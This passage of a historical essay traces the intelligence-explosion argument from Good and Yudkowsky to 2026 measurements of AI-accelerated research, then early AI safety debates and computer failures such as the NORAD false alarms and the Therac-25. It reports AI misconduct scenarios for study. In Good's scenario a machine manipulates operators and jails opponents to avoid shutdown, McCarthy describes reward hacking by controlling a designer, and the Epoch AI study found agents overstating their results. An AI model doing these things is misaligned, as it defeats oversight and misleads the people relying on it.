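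Yudkowsky illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on 2 December 1942. The reactor's counterpart to *r* is *k*, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces by causing fission. The reaction dies down if *k* is below 1 and grows exponentially if it is above 1. Fermi's reactor had a *k* of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down.

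The growth was that slow only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came out after a delay. If the prompt neutrons alone had given the same *k*, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, the gains from machines redesigning themselves grow only if *r* is above 1, but whether people have decades or days to react depends on how long each redesign takes. A machine that needs new chip factories for each improvement will improve much more slowly than one that only needs to rewrite its software.

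Fermi could pull out the control rod a little at a time because he understood neutrons and uranium well enough to predict what would happen. Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody understands intelligence that well. He set out three cases rather than offering the reactor as evidence that AI would cause an intelligence explosion.

In the "fizzle", returns fall off quickly. Many problems in computer science need exponentially more computing power for each equal step in performance, so a machine that invests an amount of work *w* might gain only log(*w*). If *w* is 1,000, the gain is 6.908, using natural logarithms. If the machine reinvests this, the next gain is log(1,006.908), or about 6.915, and further rounds hardly change it. In this scenario, even millions of copies of a brilliant scientist would not accomplish much more than one.

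In the "combustion" scenario, *k* is slightly above 1. The world economy is already full of intelligent people who reinvest their discoveries, and it has grown roughly exponentially for decades without exploding. AI would gradually raise that growth rate. Each system would contribute only a small part of the total, and people would have some chance to adapt. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson.

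Yudkowsky defended the idea of an "explosion" by arguing that human evolution had not needed exponentially more time for each substantial gain in intelligence. He also argued that people have never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, as an AI could with its own hardware and software. So he did not expect the steady growth of human economies to be a good guide to how fast AI would improve.

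The evolutionary evidence suggests that intelligence did not become much harder to improve between early and modern humans. It doesn't show what happens beyond modern human intelligence, and evolution was not a mind redesigning itself. The economic record does include deliberate research, but the researchers stayed about as intelligent throughout. Neither side had observed the case they disagreed about, in which a machine does a large share of the work of improving machines.

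### AI research by AI systems in 2026

By 2026 AI systems were doing some of that work. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training for another model, Luna, working from rather vague instructions. This is automated AI research, but Good's argument needs a system to produce something better than itself, and Luna was smaller than Sol. In June the AI company Anthropic said that nobody had yet achieved full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its successor without human help, but that it might come before most institutions were ready.

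The research group Epoch AI tested whether AI agents could come up with a new idea (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It asked recent models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had just published and the models had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents ran experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. The agents' write-ups overstated their results.

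*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* summarises a separate study that gave agents six days to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' human authors judged the results and rejected both.

A month after Epoch AI's results, the evaluation group METR published the strongest evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI research, based on a study from inside Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). It thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration, and it saw no strong diminishing returns and no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

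These findings are compatible. Much of AI research consists of writing code and running experiments, and agents can speed that up a great deal while people still supply most of the ideas. But the work left to people may then limit the overall speed. If a project takes people 100 days and AI eliminates 80 of them, the remaining 20 days make the project five times as fast, and improving the automated part further makes no difference. An explosion would require AI to take over the remaining work too, or at least to keep shrinking it.

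We also can't infer *r* from a doubling of speed. AI tools could double the speed of progress once without accelerating it further. For an explosion, each generation of models would have to speed up the next by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the work. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculated that if the acceleration did compound, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Good also assumed compounding in 1965, but there are now measurements that bear on that assumption.

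In October 2026, Google DeepMind said it had seen no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its production code, Decrypt reported. About 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. According to FutureSearch (2026), the company's document on its Gemini 4 Argon model listed its warning levels for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached. But in an interview published on 29 November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

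Both statements may be true. Kavukcuoglu was talking about AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Such help could be essential and still leave the pace unchanged if each new model is harder to improve than the last. In the simple model, this corresponds to an *r* of about 1. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest a higher *r*, at least for one company over about a year.

### Good's later views on control

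Good had meanwhile become more worried about whether machines would have the docility he had asked for in 1965. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), he proposed an association to deal with the dangers of ultraintelligent machines. He argued that even if the chance of building one soon was small, the consequences, good or bad, would be so enormous that it was not too early to consider them. He hoped people would thoroughly discuss the implications and safeguards by 1980.

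Good did not think that people could rely on switching the machine off. In a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, the machine first advises its owners to hire older men who aren't worried about losing their jobs as its operators, and to pay them well. It later replaces them with robots. It has its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. Wiener had worried that an operator would not know when to press the switch. Good described a different problem, in which the operator might know when to press it but the machine had chosen him. Good concluded that people needed to watch the machines' "motivation", as they should with politicians.

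Good was oddly calm about the worst outcome, in which machines that were not conscious replaced people. The machines might form a complex society, but nobody would be there to find it interesting. He gave this "zombie world" a value of zero, which he thought was more than many human societies had been worth, because most of their people lived in misery while a few lived in luxury.

In 1982 Good returned to the idea of asking the machine for help. Philosophers had not settled the basic questions of ethics in 2,500 years, so it was unclear what an ethical machine should do. Good wrote that we could not rule out building an ultraintelligent machine first and then asking it to solve those problems. This idea has the same difficulty as his 1965 condition, because the machine would have to be safe enough to ask before anyone had settled its ethics.

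In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society, an engineers' association, gave Good, then in his eighties, its Computer Pioneer Award. He submitted a short autobiography, written in the third person, but nobody read it aloud at the ceremony. Barrat later got a copy from Leslie Pendleton, Good's friend and assistant for many years. In it, Good recalled the opening sentence of his 1965 paper, which he attributed to the Cold War, and said he now suspected that "survival" should be "extinction". In 1962 he had imagined the American and Russian machines agreeing to merge, but now he thought that international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings.

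## Why did AI researchers not take up the warnings before the 1990s?

Good had hoped that by 1980 people would have thoroughly discussed the dangers of ultraintelligent machines and the safeguards against them. Some AI researchers discussed the dangers, but hardly any worked on safeguards. Progress was slow enough to make the problem look remote, and the effects of computers on jobs and privacy looked much nearer. Researchers who depended on public money also had a reason not to alarm anyone. These reasons only partly explain why people who took the danger seriously did so little about it.

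### Failed forecasts

In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued. He also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 paper for the research institute RAND, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared these forecasts with the results.

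The chess program that Simon wrote with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw had lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation, which Dreyfus considered the field's clearest failure. He also traced the geometry proof that had impressed Good in 1962 back to Pappus, around AD 300. A leading cyberneticist had written that the greatest mathematicians of 2,000 years had failed to notice this proof.

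Dreyfus saw the same pattern everywhere: an early dramatic success followed by unexpected difficulties. He thought the difficulties all arose because computers lacked people's ability to sense what matters in a situation without checking every detail, and to tolerate ambiguity. He argued that nobody could program a digital computer to do either.

In 1959 Wiener told a meeting of philosophers that chess machines could answer a master's moves with the textbook replies until some point in the middle game. Dreyfus's report traced this to a claim that Simon's program, which was still being debugged, was good in the opening. Anyone who knew how badly the programs played had a reason to discount what Wiener said about them, although the main argument of his warnings did not depend on chess.

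Papert answered in 1968 that AI research had not stagnated. Dreyfus had relied on old papers, he said, and a program had beaten Dreyfus at chess while one of Dreyfus's papers was in press. Papert compared AI with aviation, whose pioneers had built and flown whole aeroplanes, whereas the engineers working on supersonic airliners each solved a specialised problem. An outsider could mistake that change for a lack of progress. He also objected that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the "puny machines" of the first decade, and asked whether a computer with a million times their capacity would do no better. This was a good question, since deep learning later depended on that kind of growth in computing capacity.

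Papert agreed that robots like Asimov's would bring "grave social and psychological problems". He wanted to write about how to fit people and machines into one system of thought, but felt obliged to deal with Dreyfus's errors first. So the dispute about whether AI was possible took time from at least one researcher who wanted to discuss what it would mean.

Other sceptics had more influence on funding. Britain's Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to assess the field, and in *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey* (1973) he concluded that no part of it had yet produced the major impact that researchers had promised. He blamed much of this on the "combinatorial explosion". A program that considers 10 options at each of 3 steps has 1,000 sequences to examine, but with 10 steps it has 10 billion, so a method that works on a small problem may be useless on a realistic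 one.

Lighthill's report led to severe cuts in British AI research. In the United States, the military research agency DARPA, which had paid for much of the field, also became less willing to support open-ended work in the 1970s. Researchers later called these periods of reduced funding "AI winters". Another began in the late 1980s, after many companies found that expert systems, which apply rules taken from human specialists, were expensive to maintain and unreliable outside a narrow area.

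Even so, some AI researchers thought the danger was substantial. In 1973 Donald Michie, who directed machine intelligence research at Edinburgh, reported a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists, summarised in AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*. Almost all expected human-level machines to take at least 20 years, with answers split between 20 years, 50 years and longer. About half of those who answered a question on the risk of an eventual "takeover" by intelligent machines called the risk negligible. Most of the others called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming".

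The median forecast for human-level machines was 50 years away, or around 2022. According to AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism*, this was not much more optimistic than the forecasts experts made four decades later. Such a distant date helps explain why few people felt urgency. But a large share of the respondents apparently thought their own field might lead to machines taking over, and they continued their work much as before.

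### The meeting at Lake Como

Michie had already tried to get his colleagues to discuss the matter. In June 1972 he brought ten men, nearly all from machine intelligence research, to Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como. *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) reconstructed the meeting from archives. The papers Michie selected included Good's 1965 article on the ultraintelligent machine but not Wiener's 1960 article in *Science*.

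The group listed several risks. People might lose control because they could not understand complex systems, or lose freedom by handing decisions to machines. Autonomous networks running a city might disregard human values. Machine intelligence might help "political megalomaniacs", and countries might compete ruthlessly to develop it. As countermeasures, the group suggested state monitoring of access to large databases and research on programs that could understand other programs. But the statement they all signed called for no action, on the grounds that machine intelligence needed more time to develop.

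John McCarthy, who had coined the name "artificial intelligence", was doubtful about the meeting from the start, but he did not think the warnings were absurd. He believed that people could probably make programs more intelligent than humans in every way, though it might take anywhere from five to 500 years. He also believed that a machine equal to a person would become much more intelligent with the next generation of computers. In his 1973 memorandum *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence*, he again wrote that machines would ultimately be able to do any intellectual task that people can.

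He favored waiting because he thought machines would not want freedom or power unless someone made the effort to program such motives into them. He thought it would be easier and better to have them tell people how to achieve goals within given limits. He also expected that by the time researchers understood intelligence well enough to build it, they would know much more about which policies to adopt, and could ask the machine as well.

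This is Samuel's argument again, and it assumes that people will build AI by understanding it. McCarthy saw that they might instead build a system that improved itself without anyone understanding the improvements, and he thought this might be dangerous. If its designer rewarded such a machine by pressing a button, the machine might find it easier to control the designer than to please him. Later researchers called this reward hacking. McCarthy dismissed the danger only because the self-improving programs of 1972 were too primitive to do any harm, which was a weak reason for leaving the problem alone if the wait might be as short as five years.

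Powell argues that the group was disingenuous in saying it was too early to speculate, since it speculated freely, and that it said this partly because of worries about funding. Lighthill submitted his report in 1972, and Michie knew that it would threaten his own laboratory. In April 1971 Michie had planned a meeting entirely about threats, with a title that mentioned the "social responsibility" of researchers. By the time it took place, the title mentioned "social implications" instead and the agenda included benefits.

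Michie's fear for his grants fits the timing, but it explains the rest of his behaviour less well. He had more to lose than anyone else at the meeting, yet he was the one who kept raising the subject. He proposed a two-year study and tried to arrange further conferences in 1974, 1975 and 1976. Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a banker and the only participant from outside the field, warned him that the others showed little support for the study. Their indifference seems to have been a bigger obstacle than Michie's fear.

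The evidence that fear of alarming people affected research is stronger in industry. Histories of the field report that around 1960 IBM's shareholders complained about money spent on game-playing and theorem-proving, while its salesmen found that talk of electronic brains frightened customers. IBM cut back its AI research, and its salesmen told customers that computers did only what people told them to do. Samuel was working at IBM when he gave Wiener much the same answer, but he still held this view decades later, so there is no reason to doubt he meant it.

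### Jobs, privacy and human uniqueness

AI researchers were more willing to discuss products they expected within a few years. For *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (1973), Firschein, Fischler and colleagues asked AI experts when various products would appear and what effects they would have. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and can then revise their own.

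The team began with 21 possible products, which they put before a workshop of engineers in San Francisco. They asked the participants to imagine that they were advising the board of a company called International Artificial Intelligence Products. Forty-one AI experts then took part in the Delphi study, which had three rounds and needed about five hours of each expert's time. The team described some of the results in IEEE Spectrum (1974), an engineers' magazine:

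| Product | Expected prototype | Possible harm or difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Identification by voice, face or fingerprint | Late 1970s | Government monitoring of individuals |
| Factory robot that can see and handle parts | About 1980 | Loss of production jobs |
| Automatic medical diagnostician | About 1980 | Population pressure from longer lives |
| System that draws conclusions from streams of data | Early 1980s | Government monitoring of citizens |
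| Typewriter that takes dictation | Mid-1980s | Loss of secretarial jobs |
| Computer-controlled artificial organs | Mid-1980s | Deciding when a person is dead, or has become a machine |

Many of these dates were too early. Dictation software that could handle continuous everyday speech did not reach ordinary buyers until 1997. The team also acknowledged that some experts disliked the questionnaire and answered it half-heartedly, and that true experts tended to underrate their own expertise while novices overrated theirs.

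The article also discussed broader effects. People might have less contact with one another if machines provided company and care, and they might find it harder to say what made humans unique. Fewer people might make decisions, and society might depend completely on machines for tasks such as economic forecasting.

Loss of control appears only as dependence on machines or as a physical accident. The team pointed out that some mobile robots were already fast and powerful enough to injure people. They asked whether designers should be free to release autonomous devices into streets and homes without review, and who should decide whether a machine's built-in judgements were antisocial. They proposed a review board, like those in medicine, that could set standards and recommend laws, which was one of the more practical safety proposals of the period. But they had in mind a strong, unpredictable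 machine, and did not discuss one that might outwit its owners.

Interest in AI's social effects was fairly common by 1973. The international AI conference that year, where the team presented the Delphi study, gave three sessions to funding, applications and impact, according to *Notes on the social impacts of artificial intelligence* (1973). Michie later made the Delphi paper the only preliminary reading for a course he proposed at Edinburgh.

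Ten years later the priorities were similar. *Papers for Task Force Meeting on Future and Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (Trappl and Vasko, 1983) collected eight papers by researchers from both sides of the Iron Curtain for a meeting at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Austria. Three of the titles concern jobs or the economy, and others education and human self-understanding. Margaret Boden, a British philosopher and cognitive scientist, expected AI to "decimate" traditional manufacturing and clerical work. She also worried that home terminals would isolate people, and that the public would conclude from AI that humans were mere machines without free choice.

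Boden came closer to Wiener when she wrote about programs that give medical or legal advice. Some had taken years to write, their programmers might have retired or died, and even computer scientists did not fully understand how they worked. She thought it dangerous to replace human professionals with such systems, and recommended clearer documentation. In this scenario, people lose control gradually through staff turnover and poor records, even if the machine isn't very intelligent.

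A book based on the meeting, *Impacts of Artificial Intelligence*, came out three years later. In its introduction, Trappl (1986) began with people's questions about their jobs and privacy. He also reported that more and more of his colleagues worked for defence agencies, and that some wondered whether they were in the position of Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb. Other computer scientists were campaigning against automated weapons. By then, lack of money could not explain why researchers still gave most of their attention to other problems, because governments had started large AI programmes and American AI software companies had raised more than $100 million in venture capital. The computer scientist Richard Rosenberg chose four issues for *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society* (1988): work, privacy, social organisation, and who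 would make decisions and for whose benefit.

These priorities were reasonable because factory robots and computer databases already existed. People worried about them could study actual workplaces or propose laws, but nobody could yet observe an ultraintelligent machine.

### Weizenbaum's question

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, thought his colleagues were asking the wrong question. In the mid-1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's typed statements into questions. It understood nothing, but people confided in it, and his own secretary asked him to leave the room while she used it. This disturbed him, but he was more disturbed that some psychiatrists thought such programs could treat patients. The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I* recounts a similar reaction in 2023, when OpenAI's head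 of safety described an emotional conversation with ChatGPT's new voice mode.

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum asked which decisions people should never give to computers, however capable the computers became. He allowed that a computer might make legal or psychiatric judgements, and that some might be correct. But he argued that no one should accept the basis for those judgements, because the computer had not lived a human life. He also thought scientists should not do some kinds of research, such as connecting an animal's brain and visual system to a computer, which the Delphi study had listed as a feasible product.

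Wiener objected to letting machines decide, which an engineer could in principle answer by specifying the purpose correctly or by keeping a person able to intervene. But Weizenbaum would still object if the machine worked perfectly, so these fixes could not answer him. Pointing out how slow progress was could not answer him either.

McCarthy reviewed Weizenbaum's book under the title *An Unreasonable Book* and called it moralistic and incoherent. He thought using computers as psychotherapists would be moral if it cured people, although he doubted that computer science, or perhaps even psychiatry, was capable of it. He also warned that moralising that is both vehement and vague invites abuse by people in authority. The two men mainly disagreed about whether good results are enough. McCarthy would judge a machine therapist by its patients' health, whereas Weizenbaum thought a patient needs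 to be understood by another person. Results matter a great deal in medicine, but a defendant may reasonably want more from a judge than a verdict that is statistically likely to be right.

Weizenbaum replied that McCarthy had misread him. His main point, he said, was that no single way of seeing the world, including the scientific one, is enough to understand it. They never settled the matter. When Weizenbaum returned to the subject ten years later, McCarthy (1986) wrote in *Reply to Weizenbaum* that he had already commented on such views "at more than sufficient length". Although Michie was interested in social implications, he accused Weizenbaum of demagogy. Bruce Buchanan (1976) was friendlier in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum’s Computer Power and Human Reason*, and thought that even readers who were not alarmed by the book could benefit from "the challenge to sharpen our moral criteria".

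Weizenbaum also wrote about large programs that no one understood anymore, a problem close to Wiener's. But Buchanan presented the book as being about the immorality of giving computers work that only humans should do, and *A Computer and Its Man*, a review published by RAND, described its purpose similarly. This moral framing probably made it harder to treat control as a technical subject. Weizenbaum proposed leaving certain things undone, which gave engineers no safeguard to build or test.

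### Researchers who took the danger seriously

A few prominent researchers continued to write about much more powerful machines. The writer Pamela McCorduck interviewed many of the field's founders for *Machines Who Think* (1979), including Edward Fredkin and Marvin Minsky of MIT. Fredkin was fairly sure that artificial intelligences would eventually have goals of their own. He thought it would be very hard to keep a machine as a slave if it was a million times smarter than its owner. But he did not expect such machines to be interested in dominating people, any more than people are interested in taking nuts from squirrels. Machines could still harm people while pursuing other goals, just as people destroy squirrels' nests when they want the land.

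Minsky came closest to Wiener's view in an afterword he wrote for a 1984 edition of Vernor Vinge's science-fiction story *True Names*. He argued that it is always dangerous to give up responsibility for understanding how a machine will carry out our wishes. The more freedom a servant has to choose the means, the more ways there are for things to go wrong, and people may discover too late that it has misinterpreted their goals. He used two of Wiener's examples, the sorcerer's apprentice and "The Monkey's Paw".

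Minsky then added a difficulty that Wiener had treated more briefly. He thought that people do not have one clear set of wishes, although they like to think they know what they want and merely have trouble expressing it. If he was right, even a programmer who could state any goal perfectly would not know which one to state. He saw the greatest risk in programs designed to make themselves more powerful, since a slight error in their design might lead them to put their own goals ahead of ours. They might also restrict people's freedom to protect them. Minsky was one of the most influential people in AI, but he put these warnings in the back of a science-fiction book and did not turn them into a research programme.

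Ray Solomonoff, who had attended the 1956 Dartmouth workshop where AI got its name, was more interested in how much time people would have. In *The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence* (1985), he set out milestones from a general theory of problem solving to a machine with many times the ability of the whole computer science community. He considered what would happen if people spent a fixed amount every year on machines that did computer research. As computers became cheaper, the same money would buy more of these machines, which would make computers cheaper still.

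A simplified example shows why this could go quickly. Suppose human researchers take four years to halve the cost of computing, and that the amount of research doubles with each halving. The next halving takes two years, the one after that takes one year, then six months, and so on:

4 + 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 8 years

In theory, the cost falls to zero within eight years. Solomonoff called such a moment an "infinity point". He did not expect anything infinite to happen, because equations like these usually stop being valid before that point. The example also assumes that each halving needs the same amount of research. If each one needs twice as much as the last, the cost still halves every four years and there is no explosion. Solomonoff's practical suggestions were about how society could make good use of very rapid growth, and he paid less attention to controlling the machines.

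Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected people to lose control to machines and did not regret it. In *Mind Children* (1988), he estimated the brain's computing power at about 10 trillion calculations a second by comparing the retina with programs that did similar visual processing, then scaling up to the whole brain. If computers kept improving at the same rate, a $10 million supercomputer would reach this before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. Machines with that much computing power would still need the right programs to think like people.

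Moravec regarded intelligent machines as humanity's children. He expected them to work for people for a while and then go their own way as humanity faded out. He also imagined that some people might join them by transferring their minds into machines. Butler had described a similar succession in 1863 and ended by demanding that people destroy every machine. Moravec welcomed the succession, so he had little reason to look for a way to prevent it.

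## What did weapons computers and machine accidents teach engineers?

While Moravec wrote about machines that nobody could yet build, other engineers were dealing with the failures of machines already in use, such as the computers that warned of nuclear attack, a radiation therapy machine and factory robots. None of these machines was intelligent or had goals of its own, but some killed people, and false alarms from others sent bomber crews running to their planes.

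### False alarms of nuclear attack

On 5 October 1960, the computers of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, reported a massive Soviet missile attack with a certainty of 99.9 per cent. A radar at Thule in Greenland had picked up the rising moon. According to the computer scientist Alan Borning, in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (1987), nobody had thought about the moon when specifying how the system should act. By most accounts, the officers on duty doubted the warning partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

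On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, though the president was not aboard. Software that simulated an attack had got into the live warning display during a test. Newspapers blamed someone who had loaded the wrong tape, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the precise failure.

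Accounts differ on how close this came to disaster. Borning describes a six-minute alert, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, in *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015), reports that satellite data then did not confirm an attack. But the National Security Archive, in a headline summary, says that after eight minutes NORAD had concluded an attack was under way. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

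Early on 3 June 1980, screens at the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska showed two missiles coming from submarines, then more 18 seconds later. Officers phoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The screens cleared, then showed land-based missiles, while screens at the Pentagon showed missiles from submarines. About 100 B-52 crews received orders to start their engines, and a command aircraft took off in Hawaii. Senior officers at the three command posts conferred, noticed that their screens disagreed and the displays followed no logical pattern, and cancelled the alert after three minutes and 12 seconds. NORAD left the equipment as it was to see whether the error would recur. It did three days later, and crews started their engines again.

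Investigators traced the fault to a 46-cent chip in a computer that passed messages from NORAD to the other command posts. NORAD constantly tested the lines by sending messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip apparently changed some of the zeros, so that 000 became 002 or 200.

Borning was astonished that such critical messages had none of the standard protections against errors. One of the simplest is a parity bit, an extra digit that makes the number of 1s in a message even. To send 0000, which is zero in binary, the sender adds a 0 because the number of 1s is already even. If a bad chip then turns 0000 into 0010, which is two, the receiver counts a single 1 and rejects the message.

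Repairing the system cost over $16 million, according to 1985 testimony by the General Accounting Office (GAO), the US government's auditor. The GAO's 1981 report, *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, had also blamed poor management and an attempt to adapt unsuitable computers.

During one of these alarms, a military aide woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning. The aide reported 250 missiles and then, in a second call, 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from phoning the president when the aide called again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979. Kimball (2019), for the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980, which fits better with the time of the call because the alarm that day came at about that hour.

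In his 1987 paper, Borning wrote that he had been unable to find out whether Soviet warning systems had failed in the same way, but one had in 1983. Shortly after midnight on 26 September, a Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a malfunction. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, that he did not trust the new system, and that ground radar showed nothing. The likely cause was sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Relations were already tense because Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Petrov's story became public only in the 1990s.

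The technical causes had little in common, but each time people had a few minutes to check the computer's warning against other evidence. Defence secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that another false alert was possible but that "human safeguards" would prevent any irreversible action. The political scientist Scott Sagan was less confident, arguing that officials might have reacted more dangerously if the alarms had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis.

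Borning thought that the United States had been nowhere near launching its missiles in 1979 or 1980, but he shared Sagan's worry about a crisis. People can be wrong too, especially when several mistakes seem to confirm one another. One night in November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, American commanders heard reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down, and a Soviet fleet on the move. The jets were a flock of swans, the fighters were escorting Syria's president, the bomber had mechanical trouble, and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise.

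Borning therefore objected to launch-on-warning, a policy of firing missiles before the enemy's warheads land. A Soviet land-based missile took about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and an American Pershing II in Europe might have reached Soviet targets in 12 minutes or less. With less time, officials would have to trust the computers more. Wiener had worried about learning machines that decide when to push the button, but an ordinary computer could have much of the same power if the deadline were tight enough.

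The physicist Richard Garwin proposed a system that would launch about 50 missiles on satellite evidence alone, without waiting for radar. He calculated that random noise would so rarely match the secret launch code that, even under pessimistic assumptions, the risk of an accidental launch would shorten the average human life by less than a tenth of a second. Borning accepted the arithmetic but thought it misleading because it left out everything else that could go wrong. Garwin suggested launching the missiles unarmed, so that a later signal could arm them, but the Soviet Union might still see them coming and fire back.

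### The campaign against automated warfare

In 1981, computer scientists at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto began the discussions that led to Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility. Borning worked with the group, which campaigned against relying on computers in nuclear war. It also opposed the Strategic Computing Initiative, a five-year, $600 million programme that DARPA proposed in 1983. DARPA planned to develop a robot vehicle for reconnaissance and attack, an automated assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help manage battles. The programme gave AI researchers money they badly wanted, but the campaigners doubted that anyone could trust its products in war.

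Their other main target was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which President Reagan announced in March 1983. Reagan wanted a defence that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". An official study estimated it would need 6 to 10 million lines of code. The system would have to attack missiles within about 90 seconds of launch, so people would have almost no part in the decision.

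David Parnas, a software engineer with more than eight years' experience of military aircraft programs, joined a panel that advised the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) on computing. He resigned on 28 June 1985 and submitted eight short essays, published as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985). He argued that nobody could ever have good reason to trust the SDI's software, though he did not object to weapons research in general.

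Parnas began with the difference between software and most other engineering. If a bridge can carry 10 tonnes and 11 tonnes, an engineer can be fairly sure that it can carry 10.5. Engineers can't make the same assumption about a program, because changing a single digit can change everything it does next. They also can't test every case. A program with just 100 independent yes-or-no settings has 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations, or about 10³⁰. Testing them all at a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years.

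Programmers make software reliable by using it and repairing it. Parnas described how programmers flew to navy ships by helicopter, and how trucks that carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. Nothing short of nuclear war could realistically test the SDI's software, and it would have to work the first time. The war might be over in about an hour, and the enemy could change the characteristics of its missiles and decoys beforehand.

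Parnas did not expect AI to help with missile defence. Researchers improved their expert systems by adding a new rule whenever the program met a case it couldn't handle. He trusted the resulting programs even less than ordinary badly organised ones, because "One never knows when the program will fail". He also asked whether any human expert could reliably tell warheads from decoys in flight, since without such an expert there was nobody to copy the rules from.

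Mathematical proof could not settle the matter either, because a proof can show that a program matches its specification but not that the specification describes what people want. Borning pointed out that even a perfect proof would not have prevented the false alarm of 1960, since the specification did not account for the moon. This is a version of the problem Wiener had described, but it does not require a machine that learns.

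Other scientists thought Parnas had given up too soon on an idea still at an early stage, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel*. A month after the resignation, McCarthy (1985) wrote a letter accusing the software critics of "speaking beyond their competence" to help the campaign against the SDI. The charge hardly fits Parnas, who had worked on software engineering for 20 years, often for the military.

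Another official panel, the Eastport Study Group, had a better reply. It recommended a network of battle stations that would need only loose coordination. Borning answered that each station would still have to do the whole job, and that the stations would affect one another anyway. For example, when one station destroyed a warhead, the noise might confuse another's sensors.

Parnas's case is strongest against Reagan's original aim. A defence that stopped only some missiles might still discourage an attack, and engineers could have some confidence in it without expecting it to be perfect. But no government would give up its own missiles in return for a partial defence. The United States never built the full system, so neither side's predictions were properly tested.

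### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave at least six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Several of them died of their injuries. Nobody investigated the accidents officially, so *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructed them from lawsuits and government records.

The machine could treat patients with a beam of electrons or with X-rays. To produce X-rays, it made the electron beam about 100 times as strong and fired it at a metal target, and a cone-shaped filter spread out the X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each treatment. If the strong beam came on without the target and filter in its path, it could burn through a patient.

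On the earlier Therac-20, independent circuits and mechanical interlocks prevented this. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), did not duplicate all of them on the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. One programmer had written that software over several years, starting from the program for the older Therac-6 and borrowing some routines from the Therac-20.

On 21 March 1986, at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, a man came in for his ninth treatment. The accident happened like this:

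1. The operator typed "x" for X-ray, the usual treatment, when she meant "e" for electron.
2. She reached the bottom of the form, and the program began to set the machine's magnets for X-rays, which took about eight seconds.
3. She noticed her mistake, moved the cursor up, corrected it and returned to the bottom before the eight seconds were over.
4. The program checked for changes only while it set the first magnet, so it missed her correction and kept the X-ray settings.
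5. Another part of the program, running at the same time, did read the correction and moved the turntable to the electron position.
6. The screen said "beam ready", and she turned the beam on.

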